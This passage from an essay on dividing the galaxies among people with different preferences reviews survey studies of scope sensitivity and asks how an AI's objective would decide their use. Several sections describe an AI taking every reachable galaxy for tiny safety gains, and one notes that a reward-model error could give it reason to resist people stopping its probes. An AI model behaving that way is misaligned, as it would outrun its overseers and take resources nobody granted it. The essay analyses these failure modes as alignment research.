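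Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread, but nothing would then stop its inhabitants from creating suffering there. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless people could be sure that a nightwatchman would enforce its narrow rules and nothing else, which nobody can guarantee today.

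### When there is little to gain from trade

The Milky Way bargain works because one side is easy to satisfy. If both sides have linear preferences and want different things, one side can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. They then have nothing to offer each other, and even perfect enforcement wouldn't help.

Groups with different aims can sometimes share resources instead of dividing them. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group owns ten billion galaxies, and a galaxy of blissful sages is 90% as good for each group as a galaxy devoted entirely to its own aim. If they fill all twenty billion galaxies with sages, each group gets the equivalent of eighteen billion galaxies instead of ten. But if the mixture is only 40% as good, each gets the equivalent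 of eight billion and would do better alone. Forethought expects the second result to be more common, because the best way to produce one kind of value is probably very specific and unlikely to produce much of another.

People with similar values may find it hardest to trade with each other. Annie and Bob might both think that worship is the most important thing in the universe but want to worship different gods, and no ceremony would satisfy both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

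So if the correct moral view is linear, much depends on how much its supporters own before trading starts. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. The altruists could outbid people who barely care about galaxies, but for each altruist there would be about 99 other people who also wanted as many galaxies as they could get. The altruists might also disagree about what to do with the galaxies they won.

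### Threats

Trade can also give people a reason to do harm. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, Alice spends his resources on something he doesn't value. In both cases he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

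Owners who have no view about their galaxies may be especially well placed to make such threats. They are willing to sell a galaxy for little, but they could also threaten to fill it with suffering unless somebody pays them not to, and carrying out the threat would not require them to give up anything they value. An owner with plans for the galaxy would have to sacrifice those plans.

A small number of threats might ruin the future. Suppose people use 99% of the galaxies well and the other 1% go to carrying out threats. If a galaxy full of suffering is a hundred times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, the suffering outweighs everything else. Forethought also worries that people with the right moral views will be less willing than others to make threats, and may therefore lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. Its researchers haven't studied the problem closely,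 and little public work exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage them.

A nightwatchman that prevented anyone from creating astronomical suffering would remove the worst threats. It might not stop milder ones, such as an owner threatening to build on a galaxy that preservationists loved. Such a threat can be hard to tell from an ordinary asking price.

### Majorities and rulers

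A majority could block a bargain by voting against it. Suppose most people find galaxies full of digital minds slightly distasteful. In a market, the utilitarians could pay them to put up with it, and the payment might be small. In a referendum, the same people could ban it without giving anything up, however much it mattered to the minority. Forethought adds that people may vote to show loyalty to their group rather than to express a considered opinion.

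*AI 2040*'s ban on slavery and torture would be worth having, and its supporters probably wouldn't want to trade it away. But in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a commenter thought these rules were far from enough, since large parts of the universe would still go to religious or secular fanatics. Another replied that Europeans once fought constant wars over religion, each side convinced that the other's victory would be a disaster, and that agreeing to tolerate each other had worked better than almost anything else they tried. This is a good argument for tolerance as a way to keep the peace, but it doesn't address the complaint that the fanatics' galaxies could have been put to far better use.

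Forethought's hopes for trade also require that at least some of the people with power hold the right view and want to act on it. It considers minorities as small as one in a million. Such a minority would have 8,000 members among eight billion people, and they might achieve a great deal if they could trade. If twenty people chosen at random ruled the universe instead, the chance that any of them belonged to the minority would be about 0.002%. One commenter compared a universe divided among twenty owners to an AI that spares the solar system and turns everything else into paperclips. The comparison is a little unfair, because the twenty might use the universe well, but the rest of humanity couldn't buy anything from them if they didn't want to sell.

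Governments might own the cosmos instead of individuals. A treaty between the United States and China could give each country a share, and in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be entirely happy to give up half the universe for a deal that worked, though he recognises that others may not be. The risk is that each half would belong to whoever controlled the government. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human workers or soldiers. A citizen who wanted to fill a galaxy with happy people, or to keep one empty, would then need permission from one of the two owners.

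## What studies show about people's preferences over very large numbers

There is only indirect evidence about whether people would want to sell their galaxies, settle them or vote to leave them empty. Researchers have asked people what they would pay to save birds, how large a happy civilisation should be and how bad it would be if humanity died out. They have rarely specified a population above ten billion, which would fit into a small part of one galaxy. Still, if people's answers have stopped changing as the numbers grow by that point, it would be surprising if they started changing again at twenty billion galaxies.

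### Paying to save birds

The best-known study is *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon paid a research institute to carry it out after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to claim compensation on behalf of people who would never visit the coast but still minded the damage. The usual way to estimate such a loss is contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay to prevent it. The study tested how accurate this method was.

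The researchers recruited shoppers at two malls in and around Atlanta, and 1,205 of them completed a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil. A new rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and consumers would pay for this through higher prices. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, with the nets saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The researchers asked for the most the shopper's household would agree to pay each year.

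The researchers threw out answers they considered invalid, such as protests and sums too large for the household's income, and kept 855. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. Individual answers varied so much that the number of birds may still have had a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that people might have been willing to pay up to $37 more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, which would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

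Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, since it made the surveys look unreliable. Desvousges later wrote that the result surprised him, because he had expected the method to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment compared preventing damage from small oil spills with preventing damage from spills of any size, and had much the same result.

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch explained answers like these as the purchase of moral satisfaction. On this account, people pay for the feeling of having helped a good cause, and $25 buys that feeling whether the nets save two thousand birds or two hundred thousand. People do have preferences about the birds, but the number saved has little to do with what they are buying.

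The study's details suggest some more ordinary explanations too. When the researchers tested early drafts of the questionnaire, many people estimated what the programme would cost rather than what it was worth to them, and a net over a pond costs the same however many birds it saves. Several others worried that children might be falling into the ponds. The researchers reworded the questionnaire to deal with both problems, but they couldn't be certain that every shopper then answered the intended question. They also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route. Anyone who thought in percentages would have seen hardly any difference between the first two. The same thing could easily happen with galaxies, since a million sounds like a great many but is only 0.005% of those within reach.

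Economists who defend contingent valuation reply that many well-designed surveys do find people willing to pay more for larger quantities. This may well be right, but paying more is far from paying in proportion. It would also be unfair to expect proportional payment. Someone who would give $80 a year for 2,000 birds would have to give $8,000 for 200,000, which few households could afford even if they cared about every bird equally. So surveys of this kind are fairly good for detecting people who ignore numbers altogether, but bad for distinguishing a linear preference from a satiable one.

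People seem to respond more to quantity when they can see the amounts side by side. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, notes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that each shopper surveyed saw only one number, whereas people in shops can compare what is on offer. He cites later work in which people who chose between several levels of a good were more sensitive to the amount. But a side-by-side comparison also reveals what the researcher is interested in. A person who sees 2,000 and 200,000 on the same page may name a bigger sum for the second just to avoid looking foolish.

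Psychologists have tried to make charity donors more sensitive to numbers. In a technique called unit asking, people first say how much they would give to help one child and then how much they would give to help a group of, say, twenty. In the original experiment, people who answered only one question offered about $15 for one child and about $18 for twenty, but people who were first asked about one child offered more for the twenty. Data Colada, a blog that checks findings in behavioural science, repeated the experiment twice. The technique again increased offers for the group, but by only 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original. In both repetitions, people who answered only one question already offered more for twenty children than for one, so there was less insensitivity for the technique to correct.

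In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), Maier, Caviola, Schubert and Harris tried to go further by asking a series of questions about larger and larger groups. They call the attempt an "unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity" in the subtitle. So people's indifference to numbers is less fixed than the bird study suggests, but rearranging the questions doesn't easily remove it. An AI may not be able to learn what people want for a billion galaxies by asking about one galaxy and working upwards.

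### How many happy people are enough

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison to galaxies full of people than research on birds does. It reports nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans in total.

In one study, 789 people compared pairs of imaginary civilisations that would last for millions of years. Each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation, and one was always ten times as large as the other. About half the participants read that everybody in both civilisations was happy, and the rest read that everybody was unhappy. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

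| Populations compared | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

When the populations were happy, people clearly preferred ten thousand people to one thousand, but this preference weakened as the numbers grew and then reversed, so that on average they slightly preferred one billion people to ten billion. When the populations were unhappy, the preference for the smaller civilisation got stronger as the numbers grew. The first pattern is therefore hard to explain as an inability to grasp big numbers, because people seem to have grasped them well enough when the populations were unhappy. An AI that took these answers at face value would have much firmer instructions to prevent galaxies of unhappy people than to create galaxies of happy ones.

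The average of 3.71 is close to "no preference", but the standard deviation was 1.99, nearly the 2.0 it would have been if equal numbers of participants had chosen each of the seven options. Many people must therefore have had definite but opposing preferences, which largely cancelled out in the average.

Caviola and colleagues also asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, and the median answer was 1.5 million. Applied to the whole human race, this would require getting rid of more than 99.9% of the people now alive, which participants presumably didn't intend. The instructions didn't say whether there were other people elsewhere, so someone might think 1.5 million is a good size for one civilisation and still want a billion such civilisations. Some participants also mentioned crowding in their comments, despite the assurances about overpopulation. The experiment is decent evidence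 that people don't want a single society to grow without limit, but it doesn't show how many societies they want.

Two other experiments bear on Narveson's claim that we are neutral about making happy people. In the larger one, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to imagine adding one extremely happy person either to an empty world or to a world of ten billion people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale where 4 meant the world would be equally good with or without the new person, the average rating was 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the full one. Participants thought adding an extremely unhappy person was about as bad as adding an extremely happy one was good. Broome may therefore have been wrong to call neutrality our most common intuition, at least among American survey participants.

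Support for adding people looks weaker in other studies, though. In a study about extinction, researchers asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, and the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale. In an experiment by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, only 46% of participants thought that "many more" people with excellent lives would be better than ten billion, and 35% thought so when the lives were merely good.

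The experiment with the empty and full worlds is also one of the few that let people decline to answer. Under 2% chose the option saying that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know. This is weak evidence that few people have silent preferences, because people who answer surveys for money get used to strange questions and can click on a 5 without having a settled opinion. A better test of whether an answer reflects a settled preference is whether it stays the same when the question changes, and several of these answers didn't.

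In one study, 237 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 extremely happy people with one that had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy but still had lives worth living. When the extra people were only mildly happy, participants on average preferred the smaller civilisation. Later they were asked whether, in general, it is good for new people to come into existence if they are happy, but less happy than the average. They leaned towards yes, averaging 4.85 out of 7. More than a quarter contradicted themselves by endorsing the extra people in general after rejecting them in the particular cases. An AI trying to satisfy these participants would have to decide which of their answers to believe.

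Another 245 participants saw the unhappy version. On average, they thought it better to add 1,000 people suffering almost as badly as possible to a population suffering as badly as possible, apparently because this raised the average level of happiness. But when Caviola and colleagues asked the question in general terms, participants rejected that conclusion.

The clearest case of scope insensitivity comes from an experiment in which 213 people compared 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale with a much larger population halfway up it. Participants told to follow their gut rated their preference from 1 (definitely the smaller population) to 7 (definitely the larger). Their average rating was 2.71 when the larger population was 100,000 and 2.91 when it was a billion, so multiplying the population by ten thousand raised the average by a fifth of a point. On the total view, the billion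 people would have been 500,000 times as good as the thousand.

Other participants in that experiment were told to think long and hard, and their answers were somewhat kinder to the larger populations, at 3.28 for 100,000 people and 3.55 for a billion. The same instruction had a similar effect in the experiment with the extra 1,000 people. This is mildly encouraging for anybody who expects reflection to lead towards the total view. But the reflection consisted of one paragraph of instructions before a short task, and the average participant still preferred the thousand people to the billion. Caviola and colleagues also warn that the total was often harder to work out than the average, so thinking harder may partly have meant doing the multiplication. In another of their experiments, only 47% of participants recognised that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40 have the same total happiness.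 (Those who got all the sums right still preferred the smaller, happier population, so bad arithmetic isn't the whole story.)

### Losing the future

A person with no opinion about the ideal population might still care a great deal whether humanity has a future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with a thought experiment from Derek Parfit that compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people rank these outcomes in that order, from best to worst, but they can disagree about which gap is bigger. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will see a bigger gap between no catastrophe and 80%, because that is where most of the deaths are, while someone who thinks mainly about the future will see a bigger gap between 80% and 100%, because only extinction rules out a recovery.

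The researchers put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, and varied the wording. Some participants read about zebras instead of people, and others about catastrophes that sterilized people rather than killing them. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who thought the second gap was bigger, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

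| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In a British experiment, a few sentences about the long term doubled the share of participants who thought extinction was uniquely bad. One explanation is that people care about the future but don't think about it unless somebody mentions it, in which case much of their silence comes from not having considered the question. Another is that the reminder, which began "please remember to consider", led participants to give the answer they thought was wanted. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both are probably true of some people.

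The wonderful future had the largest effect, but it was wonderful because of how people lived and how long it lasted, not how many of them there were. After the 80% catastrophe, humanity recovered only to its original size. A reader could therefore think that losing such a future would be uniquely terrible and still see no point in settling a second planet. That is close to Frick's position that humanity should last but needn't grow. The result gives Bostrom's supporters some reason to hope that people can be brought to care about the distant future, but no evidence that they would care about filling it with people.

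Schubert and colleagues also asked the plain question of people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, recruited partly through the effective altruism movement's newsletter. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 thought the second gap was bigger. A poll that mostly attracted people like them could easily give a very misleading picture of public opinion about the cosmos.

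A more recent set of studies suggests that people's priorities are harder to shift than their opinions. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024. In each of three samples, roughly two-thirds said extinction within the next century would be bad, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. Most participants seem to have imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so it is hard to believe that so many were truly indifferent. Some may have been weighing human losses against the harm people do to the rest of nature, and others may not have known what to say.

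Researchers asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority, and 63% agreed. When they asked 251 others to rank it against seven other goals, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People can easily call a goal the highest priority when they aren't asked to compare it with others. Similarly, they might tell a pollster that they would love to see the galaxies full of life, but care more about everyday goals such as better public transport.

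Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became the top priority. This was meant to make them notice how much bigger a risk to the whole world would be. When asked the same question about human extinction, these participants gave a median answer of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But the two groups answered almost identically when choosing between preventing extinction and spending on present needs. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its importance, and this made no difference to their priorities either.

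The order of the questions, which neither experiment tested, may have influenced people's priorities more than the training did. In the first experiment, participants who had not considered the city leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, averaging 0.54 on a scale from −3 to 3. In the second, participants who had received no training leaned the other way, averaging −0.68. Both groups were Americans from the same recruitment website, and they compared extinction with the same five issues, only two months apart. One visible difference is that the second group estimated how likely extinction was before making the comparison, while the first group did so afterwards.

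### Asking about the galaxies themselves

Most people in these studies readily answer questions about large populations or the distant future, which gives little support to the idea that they have nothing to say about them. But their answers tend to be a weak guide to anything beyond the question asked, and it would be risky to apply them to the galaxies. Killing everyone alive is very different from leaving a lifeless galaxy alone, and a universe with ten billion people in every reachable galaxy would have about twenty billion times as many people as a civilisation of ten billion. Most participants were also Americans who spent a few minutes on the task and had no chance to discuss it.

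The rating scales also fail to distinguish Ana's indifference from Ben's incomplete preferences. If the midpoint of the scale is labelled "no preference", both will choose it.

A better study would survey a random sample of people from many countries. The researchers would describe a lifeless galaxy and explain that settling it would take nothing from anyone on Earth and that the settlers could never return to crowd them. Participants could answer that the galaxy would be better full, better empty or exactly as good either way, that they couldn't compare the two, or that they had never thought about it. Anyone who chose neither full nor empty would then be asked the question again, with each settler given one extra good year of life. This would help to distinguish people who consider the two outcomes equally good from people who have no ranking of them.

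Next, the researchers would have to vary the number of galaxies. Separate groups could consider one galaxy, a thousand or a billion, and everyone could later see all three together, to show how much of any sensitivity to the number came from the comparison. The researchers could also offer a choice between a thousand flourishing galaxies for certain and a coin toss for three thousand or none. A person with a linear preference should take the coin toss, and a person who is nearly satisfied by the first hundred should refuse it. People often dislike gambles of any kind, so the researchers would need to test the same participants on similar bets about something familiar, such as money.

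It would also be useful to know what people would accept in exchange for a galaxy. Estimates of $250 or $25,000 rest on guesses about how attached the owners would be. A researcher could tell participants that they had each inherited two and a half galaxies and ask for the lowest price they would accept. The researcher could ask first without giving the buyer's plans, and then again with a buyer who planned to fill the galaxies with happy people, build shrines to himself or keep them as a nature reserve.

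The most expensive part of the study would be giving participants time to deliberate. They could meet over several weekends to hear and debate the best arguments for the total view, the person-affecting view and the preservationist view. Half the groups would hear the arguments in the opposite order, and everybody would answer the questions again six months later. If people's answers depended on which argument they heard first, that would support Carlsmith's worry that reflection partly creates the values it is supposed to uncover. If most participants settled on similar answers and kept to them, an AI would have fairly definite preferences to satisfy, though a few weekends of deliberation fall far short of what people mean by idealised preferences.

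Even then, people's answers might not match what they would do. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which people typically said they would pay 35% more than similar people paid in cash. Researchers can check such answers about deer-hunting permits or strawberries by selling some, but they can't yet do that with galaxies.

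## What an AI would do with resources that nobody has a preference about

An AI able to reach distant galaxies would either use them or leave them alone, even if nobody had worked out what people want. Where people have no preference, the AI's design largely determines what happens to the galaxies, and few designs reliably leave them unused.

### When every use is a tie

Suppose an AI's objective depends only on how people on Earth are doing. A distant galaxy then gets the same score whether it is empty, full of happy people or packed with idle machinery, so the objective gives the AI no way to choose.

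Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) simulated a small version of this problem in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They put a robot among three apple trees and gave it zero reward whatever it did. Everything it could do was optimal, so they describe its behaviour as arbitrary. Another robot, which lost points for changing anything, did nothing.

When options tie, a program still has to pick one, and its way of picking can be arbitrary without being random. It might take the first option on a list, the easiest to carry out or the one most like its training examples. If a programmer adds a rule that the AI should do nothing when options tie, that one line of code may leave most of the reachable universe empty. If the rule is to carry on with the current task, and the AI happens to be building solar collectors, it may fill the galaxies with them.

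Exact ties are probably rare, though. Galaxies contain matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, including goals that concern only Earth. Ana was indifferent between an empty galaxy and a full one until one of them came with an extra year of life, and an indifferent AI would respond to much smaller advantages than that.

### Why a modest goal can still take everything

Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep a common-sense utopia going in the solar system for a billion years, with a score of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With the resources of one galaxy, its chance of success is 0.999999. Nine more galaxies would give it spare factories, better defences and more computers to check its plans for mistakes, raising the chance to 0.9999999. The improvement is tiny, but the objective doesn't penalize taking the extra galaxies, so the AI takes them.

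The same reasoning applies to the next ninety galaxies. Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million divided by the number of galaxies the AI controls. Each additional galaxy then lowers that chance, until the AI has all twenty billion and the chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. In reality, the gains might run out much sooner, because every backup could share the same software fault. But as long as taking another galaxy has no downside, any gain above zero is a reason to take it.

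Lowering the target doesn't solve the problem. If the designers tell the AI that 0.999999 is good enough, every plan that reaches it is equally acceptable, including one that uses every galaxy.

A satiable goal does make an AI less willing to gamble. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) describes human values as quite satiable because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. He suggests that giving a superintelligent AI a highly satiable goal could be technically easier than fully aligning it with what humans want. Such an AI would probably be a better neighbour than one with a linear goal. In the example above, it could never gain more than one in a million by expanding, so it would stay at home if expanding had a greater than one-in-a-million chance of starting a disastrous war. But its reluctance to fight would give it no reason to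 leave alone the galaxies it could take without a fight.

### Limits and costs

To keep the AI from taking galaxies it barely needs, the designers could penalize it for each one it takes. The table uses the same assumption about failure and measures the penalty on the same scale, where 1 is complete success. The AI expands until another galaxy would reduce the chance of failure by less than the penalty.

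| Charge per galaxy | Galaxies the AI takes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 million | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

Even a tiny penalty for using resources would lead an AI to leave nearly all the galaxies unused. The penalty could come from people's preferences, since a few preservationists might care enough about leaving the galaxies alone. If nobody cares, the designers have to add the penalty themselves, and they are then deciding that the galaxies should stay unused.

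A fixed limit, such as one galaxy, is simpler but easier to get around. An AI could obey it and still build a second AI that had no limit, unless the rule also covered anything the first AI created. The first AI might also try to keep other settlers out of the galaxies it wasn't allowed to use, in case they became a threat.

Penalties for changing things can also go wrong. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, a toy train ran around a track. A robot that lost points for any difference from the starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. Stars move and burn their fuel on their own, so an AI with a similar penalty might interfere to keep them as they are today.

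A better penalty compares the AI's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Shah and colleagues tested a version that penalises making future states harder to reach. A robot with this penalty left the train running, but it also treated using up a battery as damage. In one variant, where its instructions didn't mention the train, it let the train run out of power although the owner would have wanted it to fit a new battery. The equivalent with galaxies would be an AI that never burned a star's fuel to support settlers, even if people would have welcomed them. That may be acceptable while people are still deciding, but it favours those who want the galaxies empty.

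### When people can't compare the options

For people with incomplete preferences like Ben's, the designers could choose between two rules. A status quo rule lets the AI change something only if people rank the change as an improvement. A permissive rule lets it do anything unless people rank another available option higher.

Ben prefers Full-plus to Full but can't rank either against Empty. Under the status quo rule, the AI leaves an empty galaxy empty. Under the permissive rule, it may either leave the galaxy empty or create Full-plus, but it must not create Full while Full-plus is available.

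The permissive rule can go wrong when the AI makes several decisions in a row. Suppose it plans Full-plus, switches to Empty, and then switches to Full after the materials for the extra year of life have gone elsewhere. Ben doesn't object to either switch, but he ends up with a plan he ranks below the original. The AI can avoid this by remembering which plans it has turned down and never choosing one that Ben ranks below any of them.

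The status quo rule can also restrain an AI that wants galaxies for safety. If Ben cares about untouched nature and has no rate for trading it against safety, he may turn down an extra nine chances in ten million of success. Ana, who is indifferent, would accept the same offer. Incomplete preferences can therefore protect a galaxy, but only if the person has something at stake there. They don't protect it if the person has never thought about galaxies.

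The choice of rule matters even more when the AI serves a large group. Suppose it counts a change as an improvement only if nobody objects. Then one preservationist and one person who wants the galaxy filled are enough to prevent the group from ranking the two outcomes, even if each has a definite preference. The status quo rule gives the preservationist everything they want without requiring them to give up anything in return. Under the permissive rule, the outcome depends on how ties are broken.

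### Things people care about but didn't mention

An objective may also leave something out by mistake. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model in which a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, but the AI's objective covers only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer wants to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, so the best result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the AI maximises only revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.1, while the other two fall to zero if that is as low as they can go. The total is then about 14.

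Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles into a final state, everything omitted from its objective ends up at the lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could still move resources from something omitted to something it was maximising. They also give conditions under which any fixed but incomplete objective eventually does more harm than good. Roughly, trading one feature for another must eventually stop being worthwhile, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

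The proof assumes that people value everything the objective omits. If people don't care about a galaxy at all, the AI can destroy it without making the world worse by their standards. But a person with no view about whether a galaxy should be empty or full may still care a great deal about suffering there. The survey participants who showed little enthusiasm for larger happy populations clearly wanted unhappy populations to be smaller. An objective that mentioned only Earth would give the AI no reason to avoid creating digital minds that suffer as part of some useful computation in another galaxy.

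The harm the omission can do depends on how bad the galaxy can get. If the worst outcome were an empty galaxy, the harm would be limited for anyone who sees that as merely a missed opportunity. If the AI could fill the galaxy with suffering, the harm could be enormous. A limit on galaxies would therefore guard against suffering as well as wasted space.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the AI could hold everything outside its objective constant, which would leave the galaxies roughly as they are. They also suggest that people could keep watching and update the objective as they notice problems. Updating is guaranteed to improve outcomes only if the AI doesn't destroy resources pointlessly, people choose the right features to include, and the AI doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the AI might destroy resources pointlessly, the only safe choice in the worst case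 is to switch it off immediately. In their model, combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible outcome.

Distance makes the second remedy much weaker for galaxies. A probe would have to arrive, report what it was doing and receive a correction. Even if the probe travelled at light speed, all three journeys would be possible only if the galaxy is now within 5.5 billion light years, a third of the distance Ord calculated for a one-way signal. That region has one twenty-seventh of the volume a one-way signal could reach, and contains about 740 million galaxies. For the other reachable galaxies, people would have to get the instructions right before learning how the probe had carried them out.

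*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) repeats the basic warning, arguing that an AI can't distinguish its stand-in objective from the task the objective approximates. This seems too strong for language models, which can often explain why an instruction fails to capture its purpose. But an AI that can explain the difference won't necessarily act on it.

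### Reading preferences from the world

Shah and colleagues tried to infer the missing preferences without asking anyone. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn some of their preferences by observing those surroundings. If a fragile vase is still intact after its owner, Alice, has walked past it for years, she probably wants it to stay intact.

The algorithm considers many rewards Alice might be pursuing and calculates how likely each would have been to produce the scene the robot now sees. It performed well in the orchard, where two apples lay in a basket that had started out empty. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and went on picking them.

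The robot failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have gone. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could learn nothing about her wishes from its survival. The robot gave the vase almost no value and broke it on the way to its destination. Both robots that were penalized for causing change went around the vase.

A galaxy, like the distant vase, is untouched because nobody could touch it, so an AI would be wrong to infer that people wanted it that way. Shah and colleagues protected the vase by having the robot consider that Alice might have started anywhere in the room, since from some places her shortest path would have gone through it. That doesn't help with galaxies, because Alice couldn't have broken one from anywhere on Earth. Shah and colleagues note that a robot using this method wouldn't even infer that we want oxygen in the atmosphere,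 because we didn't put it there.

The original method worked only in small grid worlds where a computer could consider every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to more complicated simulations by training neural networks to work backwards from the present. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the system could infer how the cheetah had got there and imitate the movement. But it still had to separate what people had arranged from what they couldn't control. In the paper's example, Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, so the room isn't much of a guide to how clean he would like it to be. An empty galaxy is an even worse guide to what people would like to do with it.

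### A number for every galaxy

Many AI developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. The model gives each output a score, and developers then train the AI to earn high scores. The reward model will score a plan for a galaxy even if its training data contains nothing remotely similar. It produces only a score, so unless the developers add a way to measure uncertainty, the output can't show that people have no view about the plan.

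Tiny errors in those numbers could matter enormously. Suppose that fully satisfying everybody on Earth is worth 1. The correct value of filling a distant galaxy with some kind of machinery is 0, but the reward model gives it 10⁻⁹. Over twenty billion galaxies, the error adds up:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 20

The AI would then value the machinery twenty times as much as the satisfaction of everyone on Earth. Just over a billion galaxies, about 5% of the total, would be enough to outweigh that satisfaction. The AI could usually have both, since Earth isn't in the way. But if people tried to stop the probes, it would have a strong reason to resist them.

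The reward model's errors may not cancel out across galaxies, because the AI can put the same machinery in every galaxy and so repeat the same error twenty billion times. An error of 10⁻⁹ per galaxy would then add up to 20, whereas independent errors of that size, some too high and some too low, would typically total only about 0.00014. The AI would also search for the use with the highest score, which makes it likely to find one that the reward model overrates.

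The error per galaxy would have to be less than 5 × 10⁻¹³ to keep the total error below 1% of the value of satisfying everyone on Earth. No survey is nearly that precise. A small penalty for using galaxies wouldn't be enough either. A penalty of 10⁻¹² per galaxy would limit the AI in the table to a thousand galaxies, but here the error per galaxy is a thousand times larger than the penalty, so the AI would take them all.

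Capping the total score from distant galaxies would work better. If they could add at most 0.01 to the score, the AI wouldn't sacrifice Earth for them, though it might still fill them with machinery. Developers could also train several reward models and act only on uses that all of them approve. This would help if the models made different mistakes, but models trained on the same data might make the same ones.

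The scores may not have come from people. Smart and colleagues found that many of the alignment papers they reviewed used language models in place of human judges. In that case, anything the reward model learned about the value of galaxies would come from another AI's judgments.

This example also assumes that the AI scores each galaxy separately and adds up the scores. A reward model that gave one score to an entire future might score a million galaxies and a billion galaxies nearly the same. The error would then not grow in proportion to the number of galaxies, but the AI would also give almost no weight to losing 999 million galaxies that people might one day care about.

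### An AI that does what it is told

If an AI only follows instructions, whoever is entitled to instruct it would decide how it uses the galaxies. Without instructions, it would do nothing. This is probably the most dependable way to leave galaxies unused, but they would stay unused only until somebody made a request.

If eight billion people had the right to instruct an AI, and one of them asked for a million shrines in distant galaxies while the others said nothing, nobody would have objected. The AI would still need a rule for whether to build the shrines, ask other people first or refuse. If two people wanted different things in the same galaxy, it would also need a rule for whose instruction took priority. Giving priority to the earliest request would favour anyone who happened to think about galaxies early.

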